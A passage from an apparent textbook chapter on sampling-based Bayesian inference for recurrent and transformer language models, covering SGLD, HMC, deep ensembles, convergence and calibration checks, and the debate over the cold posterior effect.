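Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ contains a fresh standard Gaussian sample for each weight. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower energy $U$ while the noise spreads them out. As in the batch estimate of the likelihood, the factor $N/M$ makes the batch count as much as the whole data set.

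Scaling the noise by $\sqrt{\eta}$ keeps it in balance with the gradient step. Halving $\eta$ halves both the gradient step and the variance of the noise added at each step, so two half-sized steps have about the same effect as one full step. The distribution the chain converges to therefore barely depends on $\eta$, provided $\eta$ is small.

Suppose one weight has a Gaussian posterior with standard deviation 0.1, and the step size is $\eta = 0.001$. With gradients from the full data, the chain's variance is 5% too large. If each batch instead contains 1% of the sequences, the model fits well and the prior is weak, the batch gradient has a variance of about $N/M = 100$ times the posterior's curvature. This adds five times as much noise as the $\xi$ term, and the chain's variance becomes 6.3 times the posterior variance. With a step ten times smaller, it is still 1.5 times the posterior variance.

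Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, measured how batch size affects stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) on a linear regression with 20 weights and 1,000 data points, where the exact posterior is known. With an initial step size of 0.001, SGLD's samples had a KL divergence of 0.058 from the posterior when every step used all the data, close to the 0.055 that sampling error alone produces. With batches of eight, the divergence was 19.9. Their method moves each weight by a fixed distance, and the gradient changes only the probability of moving up or down. This reduced the divergence with batches of eight to 6.1.

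In theory, shrinking the step size towards zero removes the bias. The step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the chain can travel any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the errors die out. But a chain with tiny steps hardly moves, so people often keep the step size constant and accept the bias. The theory also makes assumptions that neural networks don't satisfy. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), the usual guarantees of convergence to the whole posterior do not apply even to deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units.

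When the code uses the mean loss per symbol, the noise must have standard deviation $\sqrt{2\eta/N}$, as Duffield and colleagues show, where $N$ is now the number of training symbols. For the Penn Treebank and a step size of 1, this is about 0.0015 per weight. This scaling may also explain the implausibly large step size that Gan and colleagues list.

### From a trajectory to a forecast

To turn the chain into a forecast:

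1. Run it until the loss settles and discard everything up to that point (the burn-in).
2. Save a copy of the weights at regular intervals. Spacing the copies out is called thinning, and it matters because neighbouring steps give nearly identical networks.
3. For each saved copy, read the new sequence from the start, and average the copies' next-symbol probabilities.

On the Penn Treebank, Gan and colleagues ran 40 passes through the data, discarded four and saved a copy of the network every half pass, which gave 72 copies. Storing all 72 for their largest LSTM, which has about 66 million weights, takes 4.8 billion numbers. The averaged perplexity levelled off after about 20 copies when they were spread evenly over the run, compared with 30 when they used the earliest copies and 60 when they used the latest.

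Two changes make the chain move faster. Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size, smaller where recent gradients have been large, and scales that weight's noise to match. Gan and colleagues argue that recurrent networks need this because their loss surfaces are often steep in some directions and flat in others. Strictly, a step size that changes with position needs a correction term, which most people leave out. Momentum, in a method called stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), gives the weights a velocity $m$ that persists from step to step:

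$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, m, \qquad m \leftarrow m - \eta\,\tilde g - \eta\alpha\, m + \sqrt{2\eta\alpha}\,\xi.$$

The friction $\alpha$ drains energy out of the motion and the noise puts it back.

Full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is older and more exact. It treats the weights as the position of a particle, with $U(w)$ as its potential energy:

1. Draw a random momentum $r$ for every weight from a standard Gaussian, and compute the total energy $H = U(w) + \tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$.
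2. Simulate the particle's motion for a number of "leapfrog" steps. Each one updates $r$ by half a gradient step, then $w$ by a full step along $r$, then $r$ by another half step.
3. Accept the final position with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}}})$. Otherwise stay at the old position and count it again.

Exact motion would conserve $H$, so the sampler would accept every proposal. The simulation makes small errors, and the third step, which accepts or rejects each proposal, corrects for them exactly. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) identifies this step as what separates HMC from gradient-based optimisation. The momentum also carries the particle far between draws, and *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) describes the result as distant moves with a high chance of acceptance. The number of leapfrog steps sets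 how far each move goes.

HMC needs the gradient over all the data at every leapfrog step, and the energy over all the data for the accept-or-reject step. It is therefore mostly a reference for checking methods that need less computation, as in the large experiment by Izmailov and colleagues. SGLD and SGHMC skip the accept-or-reject step because the acceptance probability is hard to estimate from a small batch.

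### Turning the noise off

If the noise term in SGLD is $\sqrt{2\eta T}$ instead of $\sqrt{2\eta}$, the chain samples the posterior at temperature $T$ (*Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, 2025). At $T=0$ the noise vanishes, and the update is ordinary gradient descent on $U$. Duffield and colleagues show that SGHMC becomes gradient descent with momentum in the same limit. Adam, however, does not fit their family of samplers.

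A deep ensemble averages the forecasts of networks trained independently from different random starts. Each training run can be seen as a sampler at temperature zero, with no noise added to its updates. Restoring the noise makes each run a posterior sampler and the ensemble a set of parallel chains.

Duffield and colleagues add that the noise is very small when $N$ is large, so ordinary ensembles already approximate the posterior in some sense. This is less true over a whole run than for a single step, because the noise accumulates. Over the roughly 58,000 updates in 40 passes through the Penn Treebank, noise of 0.0015 per step would move a weight that the data don't constrain by about 0.35. Without noise, weight decay slowly pulls such a weight towards zero in every ensemble member, whereas under the posterior it remains as uncertain as it was under the prior.

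*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that removing the noise and then training for a long time need not give the same result as sampling for a long time and then lowering the noise. Gradient descent stops at the minimum downhill from its starting weights, whereas the distribution of a chain that runs long enough no longer depends on where it started.

The difference can be large in the one-weight network, with the same uniform prior on $w$ between −1 and 1 and the same data + + − + +. The likelihood is lowest near $w = 0.175$ and rises towards both ends, so gradient descent from uniformly random starts sends 59% of the ensemble to $w=-1$ and the rest to $w=1$. Suppose that no chain can cross the low point. The table gives the probability that the next symbol is +.

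| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.64 |
| Large deep ensemble | 0.55 |
| One long chain, left of the low point | 0.52 |
| One long chain, right of the low point | 0.85 |
| Many chains from uniform starts | 0.65 |

The ensemble finds both regions but has no networks between the two ends. A single chain covers one region well and misses the other. The parallel chains come closest, although they still put 59% of their weight on the left where the posterior puts 63%. (In this tiny network a real chain would cross easily, because the dip in the posterior is shallow.)

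### One chain or many

Parallel chains use more total computing than a single chain, since each needs its own burn-in, but they can run at the same time on different machines. Duffield and colleagues compared the two approaches using SGHMC on the 2.7-million-weight CNN-LSTM that classifies film reviews. The single chain ran for 60 passes and gave 27 networks. The parallel version used 35 chains of 30 passes each, kept only the final weights of each chain, and averaged random subsets of 15.

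The parallel chains had a slightly lower test loss, but 15 chains of 30 passes use 7.5 times as much computing as the single chain. Lowering the temperature of the parallel chains towards zero removes the noise and turns them into an ordinary deep ensemble. In this experiment, that made the predictions worse.

Bayesian deep ensembles combine ensembling with sampling. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) describes them as many short chains, each starting from a trained network. This nearly eliminates burn-in, but short chains rarely leave the region where training put them, so the share of chains in each region depends on the optimiser and the starting points.

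### The first sampled recurrent language models

Gan and colleagues did the most extensive early work on sampling the weights of recurrent networks. Their Penn Treebank perplexities are from 2016 and 2017, so they don't reflect current performance. The table covers two-layer LSTMs with 200, 650 or 1,500 units per layer that carry the hidden state from one segment to the next.

| Network | SGD | SGLD | SGD with dropout | SGLD with dropout |
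|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (200 units) | 113.45 | 108.61 | 117.85 | 125.44 |
| Medium (650 units) | 123.14 | 121.16 | 84.60 | 82.71 |
| Large (1,500 units) | 127.68 | 131.40 | 80.85 | 78.91 |

Sampling alone gave the best result on the small network, 0.04 nats per word better than SGD. On the two larger networks it was far worse than dropout, and on the largest it was worse than plain SGD. Adding sampling to dropout gained about 0.02 nats per word on the medium and large networks but hurt the small one. Gan and colleagues write that sampling consistently outperforms optimisation, but their table shows two exceptions. Sampling combined with dropout reached a perplexity of 78.91, no better than the 78.4 that Zaremba and colleagues had published for dropout alone, although Gan and colleagues attribute that gap to implementation details.

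They suggest that dropout does better on large networks because it injects more noise than SGLD. They also point out that multiplying each weight by Gaussian noise gives an update of the same form as SGLD's, with a noise variance of $\frac{p}{1-p}w^2$ for dropout rate $p$. The resemblance is loose because this noise does not shrink with the step size, and ordinary dropout restores the original weights after each step, whereas SGLD's noise stays in them.

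An ablation on the small network separated the effects of the method's two components. It compared the preconditioned sampler with RMSprop, which uses the same per-weight step sizes but adds no noise.

| | Penn Treebank perplexity | Question classification error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised, one network | 120.45 | 8.14 |
| Noise only, last network | 122.14 | 8.34 |
| Averaging only | 114.86 | 7.54 |
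| Noise and averaging | 109.44 | 7.48 |

Training with noise but without averaging made results slightly worse, as expected, since a random draw from a posterior usually predicts worse than its peak. On the Penn Treebank, averaging networks from a training run without noise gained 0.05 nats per word. Adding noise doubled that gain, presumably because the saved networks differed more from one another. On the question task, averaging alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the remaining 0.06 points are well within the variation between runs.

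The preconditioned sampler also helped on other tasks. On character-level prediction of *War and Peace*, it lowered the loss of three kinds of small recurrent network by 0.015 to 0.023 nats per character. In image captioning on the Flickr30k data set, it reached a perplexity of 15.61, compared with 17.80 for RMSprop, but adding dropout to the sampler raised perplexity to 17.05. Sampling with dropout had the lowest error on all five sentence-classification data sets.

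Gan and colleagues measured computing time only for the Flickr30k captions. Training took 20,324 seconds, 1.6 times as long as the 12,578 seconds for RMSprop with dropout. Testing with 34 saved networks took 7,047 seconds, 5.4 times as long as the 1,311 seconds for RMSprop with dropout.

### How large a network sampling now reaches

Recent sampling work on sequence models mostly uses transformers, so the 2.7-million-weight CNN-LSTM is one of the few recurrent examples. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) sampled all 10.8 million weights of a small transformer that predicts a Shakespeare corpus character by character. In their method, the weights move at constant speed and the gradient changes only their direction. The method adds no artificial noise because the random batches already make the gradient noisy.

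The simplest form of that idea failed. Batch noise is much stronger in some directions than others, which biases the samples, and the chains diverged on larger networks. Sommer and colleagues rescale each weight by the size of its gradient noise, adjust the step size automatically and reject any step with an unusually large numerical error. Without the rejections, the accuracy of a ten-class image classifier fell to about 10%, or chance.

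The four transformer chains each started from a different trained network. The perplexities are per character, at a step size of 0.0002.

| | One network | One chain | Ensemble of four | Four chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGHMC | 5.07 | 4.72 | 4.45 | 4.26 |
| Microcanonical, rescaled | 5.04 | 4.78 | 4.45 | 4.30 |

One sampling chain improved on its starting network by 0.05 to 0.07 nats per character. Training three more networks and averaging all four gained 0.12 to 0.13 nats, and sampling around each of them added another 0.03 to 0.04, so most of the benefit came from averaging independently trained networks. Sampling took about 2.6 times as long as the original training. The networks had no dropout, so the single network may be a weak baseline.

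SGHMC was slightly better than the new microcanonical method at this step size, but the new method was more robust to a larger one. At ten times the step size, the four SGHMC chains had a perplexity of 10.90, against 4.45 for the microcanonical chains.

With larger models, people sample only some of the weights. Mensch and colleagues used a language model with 350 million weights to turn film reviews into fixed lists of numbers, then sampled only the weights of a two-layer classifier that takes those lists as input. Duffield and colleagues sampled the last attention layer of Llama 3, which has 218 million of the model's 8 billion weights.

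Samplers have also run on much larger networks for another purpose. *Patterning in Practice* gives the usual target distribution, here for a model with 9 billion weights that scores the answers of other models:

$$p(w)\propto \exp\Big\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

$L_n$ is the mean loss over $n$ examples, $\beta$ acts as an inverse temperature, and the last term pulls the draws toward the trained weights $w^*$. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses such draws to study how a trained model responds to changes in its data, so they need not represent all the uncertainty that remains given the data.

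Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, question whether such draws stay close enough to the trained weights. They report that with the usual spring strength, the draws move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions, while a spring strong enough to prevent this makes the draws reflect only the prior. They experiment on Pythia-1B, a transformer with about a billion weights, varying one of its 144 components at a time and keeping the draws inside a region where the predictions stay the same. These draws measure how tightly the data constrain a component, but averaging their forecasts would by design change almost nothing.

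### Distilling the samples into one network

Gan and colleagues suggest a way to avoid running dozens of networks at prediction time, though they left it for future work. Distillation trains a single new network, the student, to imitate the averaged forecast. If $\bar p_k$ is the average probability that the samples give to symbol $k$, and $q_k$ is the student's, the loss at each position is

$$-\sum_k \bar p_k \log q_k.$$

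The student's loss against the averaged prediction $\bar p$ equals the average of its losses against each sampled network, because the loss is linear in $\bar p$. The student can therefore learn from one sample at a time while the chain is running, without the samples being stored. When the networks are recurrent, each sampled network processes the training sequence with its own hidden state, and the student learns to approximate their averaged prediction with a single hidden state.

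The student's weights are a point estimate chosen for its forecasts, unlike the MAP estimate, but they can't always match the averaged forecasts exactly. In the network whose weight can be −1, 0 or 1, with equal priors, the averaged probability of + is 0.67 after reading + + and 0.58 after reading + + − + +. A student with one continuous weight would need $w=-0.31$ to match the first probability and $w=-0.44$ to match the second. Setting $w=-0.37$ comes close to both, giving 0.65 and 0.61, and a student with more weights could do better.

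Distillation discards the disagreement between the samples. After + +, the three networks give + probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, while the student gives 0.65, which does not show whether they agreed. The student has also learned to match the networks' average only on text like its training data, so its forecasts may differ from theirs on unfamiliar text.

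## Checking an approximate posterior

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a recurrent network of useful size, so an approximation can't be checked against it directly. Instead, people use tests that a bad approximation is likely to fail. They check whether independent chains agree, whether a faster method matches HMC on a small problem, how the held-out log loss changes as more draws are averaged, whether the forecasts are calibrated, and whether $T=1$ predicts best. An approximation can pass several of these tests and still be wrong.

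### Do the chains agree?

Run several chains from different random starts and pick a number that every draw produces, such as the probability it gives to the word that actually came next at some position in a held-out text. The R-hat statistic, which Gelman and Rubin introduced in 1992, compares how much this number varies within each chain with how much it varies between chains. With $M$ chains of $N$ draws, let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $V$ the variance of the chains' means. In the version that Izmailov and colleagues use,

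$$\hat R = \frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+V}{W}-\frac{N-1}{MN}.$$

If the chains sample the same distribution and $N$ is large, $V$ is tiny and $\hat R$ is close to 1. Researchers often treat values above 1.1 as a sign of trouble. Many programs report $\sqrt{\hat R}$ instead, so a threshold of 1.1 in those programs corresponds to 1.21 here.

In the one-weight network, two chains stuck on either side of the low point in the posterior give average probabilities for + of 0.52 and 0.85. The standard deviations of that probability within the chains are about 0.16 and 0.06, so $\hat R$ is about 6, which shows that the chains have not mixed. Averaging the two chains does not fix this, because we can't tell from their output how much posterior probability each region has.

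Convergence checks should start with the predictions and then turn to the weights. In the network with one hidden unit, where $(u,v)$ and $(-u,-v)$ are equivalent, one chain may settle around $u=1$ and another around $u=-1$. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1, $\hat R$ is far above 1 for $u$ but 1 for the forecasts. A high $\hat R$ for the weights may therefore be harmless, but a high $\hat R$ for the predictions is always a problem.

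Izmailov and colleagues ran three HMC chains on an LSTM for film reviews. $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for 98% of the predicted probabilities. It was also small for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space. On the ResNet-20 image classifier, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predictions.

R-hat can only detect disagreement between the chains that were run. Two chains that both start to the left of the low point agree on 0.52, but the right answer is 0.64. Izmailov and colleagues concede that a region no chain has found may hold most of the posterior.

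Wenzel and colleagues proposed two further checks that need only one chain. In a sampler with momentum, the square of each weight's suitably scaled velocity should average to the temperature $T$ (the "kinetic temperature"). For each weight, the product $w_j\,\partial U/\partial w_j$ should also average to $T$ (the "configurational temperature"). For a Gaussian posterior with variance $s^2$, that product is $w^2/s^2$, so its average is the chain's variance divided by the correct one. The small-batch SGLD chain whose variance was 6.3 times too large would have a configurational temperature of 6.3 instead of 1. A chain trapped in one region can pass both checks, since they test only whether it samples that region properly.

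### Comparison with HMC

The next check is to shrink the network and the data until HMC is feasible, then compare the approximate method with HMC on that smaller problem. Izmailov and colleagues did this at a larger scale than earlier work, using 512 of Google's TPU chips on networks that included a CNN-LSTM with 2.7 million weights.

Most of the computation comes from the length of each trajectory. If the posterior were a Gaussian with the prior's standard deviation $\alpha$, the simulated particle would oscillate with period $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, its position would depend only on its starting momentum, which is freshly drawn, so the new position would be independent of the old one. They therefore set the trajectory length to $\pi\alpha/2$. With a prior variance of 1/40, this length is 0.248, and at a step size of $10^{-5}$ each draw takes 24,836 leapfrog steps. This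 choice assumes that the prior determines the posterior's width, and their draws support the assumption, since the posterior standard deviation was close to the prior's for most weights.

They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 draws of each as burn-in and kept the next 400, for 1,200 in total. Each draw took 105 seconds, so a chain took about 13 hours. The run used about 30 million passes through the reviews, while one ordinary network used 500 and the ensemble they compared it with used 25,000. Varying the burn-in made no visible difference, and discarding 10 draws would have been enough. For a fixed amount of computing, two or three chains did only slightly better than one.

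The HMC average had better accuracy and log loss on the reviews than a single network, a deep ensemble, SGLD or variational inference with independent weights. Calibration error was about the same for all of them. (The ensemble had 50 networks according to the main text and the settings in the appendix. A caption gives 10, which looks like a slip.)

They used two numbers to measure how closely a method that needs less compute matches HMC. Agreement is the share of test items on which the method and HMC rank the same class as most probable. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the test items. If HMC gives three symbols probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the approximation gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total variation for that item is 0.1, although they agree on the top symbol. They report both numbers only for the image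 classifier. The last column is accuracy on test images corrupted by blur, noise or other changes.

| | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 |
| One network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 |
| Variational, independent weights | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 |
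| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 |

The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two, so 94.0% is roughly the highest score any method could get. Of the methods that average, the variational posterior is the furthest from HMC, at 88.8%. Even the deep ensemble, which is not designed to approximate a posterior, is closer. The variational posterior therefore fails this check, and its respectable accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

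HMC was the worst of the six on corrupted images (last column), slightly below a single network, which weakens the case for wanting the exact posterior because it should be safer. Izmailov and colleagues reproduced this with a small feedforward network that classifies handwritten digits. With heavy noise added to the test images, the single network was right nearly 60% of the time and an individual HMC draw only about 20%. They think this happens because each draw fits the training data less well than an optimised network does, and averaging can make up for that on clean images but not on noisy ones. At a temperature of $10^{-3}$, HMC was about as robust as the single network. They ran no such test on the film reviews, so we don't know how far this applies to recurrent networks.

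An approximation can also look better on a smaller network than on the full-sized one. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) showed that for feedforward networks with Gaussian noise and activation functions like tanh, the best variational posterior with independent weights stops modelling the data as the layers get wider. A check at 16 hidden units may therefore be a poor guide to the approximation's quality at 650. It is safer to run the check at two or three sizes and look at the trend.

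### Held-out loss as the average grows

Suppose we average $K$ independent draws. Let $\bar p_k$ be the probability of symbol $k$ under the full average, and let $\mathrm{Var}_k$ be the variance of that probability from one draw to the next. If outcomes really follow $\bar p$, the expected log loss exceeds its limit by about

$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}_k}{\bar p_k}.$$

For the sixth symbol in the three-valued network, the gap in loss with $K$ draws is $0.19/K$, or 0.02 nats with 10 draws and 0.002 with 100. Each doubling of $K$ halves the remaining gap, so if going from 10 draws to 20 lowered the loss by 0.01, more draws can lower it by about another 0.01. Successive draws from a chain are correlated, so the loss falls more slowly with them.

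If the curve is still falling noticeably at the last draw, there are too few draws. If it is flat from the start, the draws make nearly the same forecasts, either because the data leave little uncertainty about them or because the chain has hardly moved. R-hat from separate starting points can help tell which. If the average levels off at a higher loss than that of the posterior mean, the approximation is probably too wide. Kong and colleagues' word-replacement posterior showed this pattern, although part of the extra loss came from averaging log probabilities.

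Plotting the loss of individual draws against time also helps. A trend means that burn-in isn't over. A high loss without a trend is normal, because single draws from a correct posterior can be very overconfident. In one of the HMC chains run by Izmailov and colleagues, the probability of the true label swung between nearly 0 and nearly 1 for some test images, but the average over draws was well calibrated.

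### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins $b$ by the probability of the top symbol and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

Suppose a language model is 90% confident on 100 words and right on 70 of them, and 40% confident on 300 words and right on 120. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, and the calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of words, is 0.05. When calibration is poor, a single trained network is usually overconfident, while an average over networks is usually underconfident, which is less often noticed. On the image classifier, Izmailov and colleagues found that the single network was very overconfident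 and that every averaging method, including HMC, was somewhat underconfident.

The deep ensemble and the variational posterior were the best-calibrated methods in that comparison, but the variational posterior was also the furthest from HMC among the averaging methods. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that an approximation is close to the posterior. The calibration measure also ignores most of a language model's forecast, since it scores only one word out of 10,000 at each position. The log loss depends on the probability of whichever word came next, so it is useful to report both.

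### Sweeping the temperature

The last check repeats the inference at several temperatures and compares held-out loss. A sampler needs its noise rescaled for each $T$. HMC also needs a smaller step size at low $T$. Izmailov and colleagues reduced it from $5\times10^{-5}$ at $T=10$ to $3\times10^{-7}$ at $T=0.03$ to keep accepting nearly every proposal. A Gaussian approximation needs less work, since in the linear case changing the temperature only multiplies the covariance by $T$.

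If the model, the prior and the inference are all correct, $T=1$ has the lowest expected loss, averaged over the data sets the model could produce. On one data set, the best $T$ can be slightly above or below 1 by chance. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported a "cold posterior effect", in which the best $T$ is far below 1. Their ResNet-20 image classifier improved markedly below $T=0.1$, and even at $T=10^{-4}$ it beat both the $T=1$ posterior and a single trained network. Their CNN-LSTM for film reviews did best at $T$ between about 0.01 and 0.2.

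Wenzel and colleagues also found that the effect had appeared in the literature for years. Papers on variational inference had multiplied the KL term by factors between 1/2 and $10^{-5}$, which amounts to sharpening the likelihood, and they knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T=1$. They asked what use there is in approximating the true posterior more accurately if it predicts badly.

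### The dispute over cold posteriors

The effect could come from the likelihood, the prior or the inference. Wenzel and colleagues thought they could largely rule out the inference as the cause. Their sampler passed the kinetic and configurational checks, and on synthetic data it agreed closely with HMC for small feedforward networks. Those data came from the model's own prior, so the model was correctly specified, and both samplers did best at $T=1$.

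Izmailov and colleagues blamed data augmentation. They reran the original image-classifier code with augmentation on and off, using two kinds of normalisation layer. The table gives the test log loss of one chain.

| | $T=1$ | $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, augmentation | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response normalisation, augmentation | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 0.401 | 0.479 |
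| Filter response normalisation, no augmentation | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling the posterior improved results when the data were augmented and worsened them otherwise, under every normalisation tested. The best result in the table came from a cold posterior with augmentation, so someone who only wants good forecasts would still cool.

It is less clear why augmentation should have this effect. Nabarro and colleagues reject the idea that it adds data and so should narrow the posterior. A person labelled the original image once, and the label was then copied to every altered version, so the copies are not independent observations. Counting them as data would also make the data set infinite, since an image can be rotated in infinitely many ways, and the prior would then have no influence. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) argues instead that augmentation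 makes the model assume noisier labels than it should, and that cooling corrects the resulting underconfidence. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), augmentation strengthens the effect when the altered data carry extra information about the source.

The reply by Nabarro and colleagues is the strongest evidence that the cold posterior effect isn't caused only by an invalid likelihood. The effect persisted in their models with a proper likelihood for augmented data, even when they used a small fixed set of alterations and could compute that likelihood exactly. But a valid likelihood can still describe the labels badly. For example, if several annotators had to agree before an image was included in a curated data set, each label is stronger evidence than the model assumes.

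Augmentation explains little about the film reviews, which matter more here. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the original CNN-LSTM code with its default settings, they got an accuracy of 0.855 and a loss of 0.35 at $T=1$, compared with 0.81 and 0.45 in the 2020 paper. They note that the 2020 paper also shows good results at $T=1$ when the batches are large. In their own HMC runs at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, $T=1$ had the best accuracy and log loss, and colder posteriors were only slightly better calibrated. They ran a single chain of 40 draws at each temperature, which is weak evidence for small differences but enough to rule out a large effect.

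Duffield and colleagues then repeated the sweep on the same network with a range of methods and five random seeds each. The Laplace and variational approximations, all diagonal Gaussians with no correlations between weights, did much better below $T=1$. SGHMC showed only a very mild version of this effect. Linearising the network improved the Laplace approximation, which otherwise performed badly, but made the variational one worse. Duffield and colleagues conclude that the effect has more to do with crude approximations than with Bayesian learning, and the evidence supports this for this recurrent network.

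### Why a narrow Gaussian can forecast too widely

It seems odd that cooling should help a variational Gaussian, which is already narrower than the posterior. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) explains this for linear regression, which can be solved exactly, assuming that the model, prior and noise level are all correct. "Mean field" means that the approximation treats the weights as independent.

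The best independent Gaussian gives each weight a variance of $1/\Lambda_{jj}$, where $\Lambda$ is the inverse of the posterior covariance. Suppose each weight has prior variance 1 and the training inputs all point in one direction, with the same value for every feature. The data then pin down only the sum of the weights. Let the posterior variance in that direction be 0.01 and leave it at 1 in all the others. For inputs of length one, the variances of the forecast are:

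| | 2 weights | 1,024 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, input like the training data | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Independent Gaussian, same input | 0.020 | 0.91 |
| Temperature that corrects it | 0.51 | 0.011 |
| Exact, input unlike the training data | 1 | 1 |
| Independent Gaussian, same input | 0.020 | 0.91 |
| Temperature that corrects it | 50 | 1.1 |

The data determined only the sum of the weights, and with 1,024 weights the approximation retains almost none of that information. An independent Gaussian can't represent weights whose sum is known but whose individual values are not, so it spreads the information thinly across all of them.

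The result holds for any training inputs, on average. With $N$ observations, noise variance $\sigma^2$, prior variance $\alpha^2$ and posterior covariance $S$, the forecast variance averaged over the training inputs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Big(d-\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,S}{\alpha^2}\Big),$$

and this formula is correct for both the exact posterior and the best independent Gaussian. The trace of $S$ is the total variance of the weights, which is never larger for the independent Gaussian. Because it underestimates the uncertainty of the weights, it overestimates the uncertainty of forecasts on familiar inputs.

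In simulations with 1,024 weights, averaged over 10,000 repetitions, the independent Gaussian at $T=1$ did far worse on familiar inputs than the MAP estimate, but at a very low temperature it matched the exact forecasts. Odgers and colleagues tested several standard regression data sets, using 500 fixed nonlinear features and 15 random splits. On familiar test data, the temperature that gave forecasts closest to the exact ones was below 1 by every distance measure they tried. On data from outside the training range, the best temperature was always higher and often above 1.

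The evidence for actual neural networks is thin. When two feedforward networks were fitted to a sine curve with IVON, the one with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals than the one with 16. The theory doesn't cover recurrent networks, but the mechanism requires only that a network have many weights and that the data constrain few directions in weight space, which is true of most recurrent networks. The mechanism could also explain why Fortunato and colleagues gained nothing by averaging predictions over draws from their Gaussian instead of using its mean.

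Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, looked for the same pattern with seven inference methods: Bayes by Backprop, IVON, a linearised Laplace approximation, and four kinds of ensemble whose members repel each other in either their weights or their predictions. They trained image classifiers on three data sets without augmentation, using four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t), temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$, and three seeds per setting.

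Changing the method affected the results much more than changing the prior, where the four curves mostly overlapped. The two variational methods had a pronounced cold posterior effect and the weakest results even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation had a good log loss but poor calibration. Ensembles whose members repelled each other's weights barely responded to temperature, and those whose members repelled each other's predictions responded slightly.

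Without an HMC reference, this experiment can't distinguish a bad approximation from a bad model. The sweep stops at $T=1$, so it would miss any better temperature above that. Cheng and colleagues also kept each prior's width fixed. They chose learning rates and batch sizes by validation accuracy, which they blame for a spike in the Laplace approximation's log loss. Still, methods that treat weights as independent respond most to cooling, as the theory predicts.

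Misspecified models can also produce the cold posterior effect. van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found it in networks that learn to play simple games by estimating the future reward of each action. They used no augmentation and tuned their sampler on one game at $T=1$, yet colder posteriors scored higher even on that game. The trained weights had heavier tails than the Gaussian prior allows, and the prediction errors often failed statistical tests for the Gaussian distribution the likelihood assumed. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed Laplace prior improved the scores. But better priors don't always shrink the effect. Nabarro and colleagues cite an image classifier for which a more realistic prior improved accuracy but enlarged the effect.

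### Reading a best temperature below 1

If the best temperature is below 1, the distribution sampled at $T=1$ was not the best one for predicting that held-out text. The first thing to check for is an arithmetic error. If a scaling mistake gives the likelihood a twentieth of its proper weight and the prior is weak, the sweep's minimum will be near $T=0.05$. Overlapping windows that count the data several times push the minimum above 1.

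The sampler is the next possible cause to check. Minibatch noise raises a chain's effective temperature, so a run labelled $T=1$ may be much hotter. In the SGLD chain with 6.3 times the correct variance, even setting $T=0$ would have left the variance at 5.3 times the correct value. If larger batches or smaller steps move the best temperature towards 1, the sampler was the cause.

Running HMC on a small version of the problem then helps show whether the approximation or the model is at fault. If HMC does best at $T=1$ and the cheap method does best at 0.1, as happened with the Gaussian approximations on the film reviews, the posterior is fine and the approximation is too wide where the data lie. If HMC also does best at a temperature below 1, the likelihood or the prior is wrong. More data should help tell which, since it weakens the prior's influence but not the likelihood's. With enough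 data, though, comparing temperatures may no longer reveal a problem, because van der Vaart and colleagues cite a proof that under certain conditions, including a large sample, tempering makes no difference to predictions.

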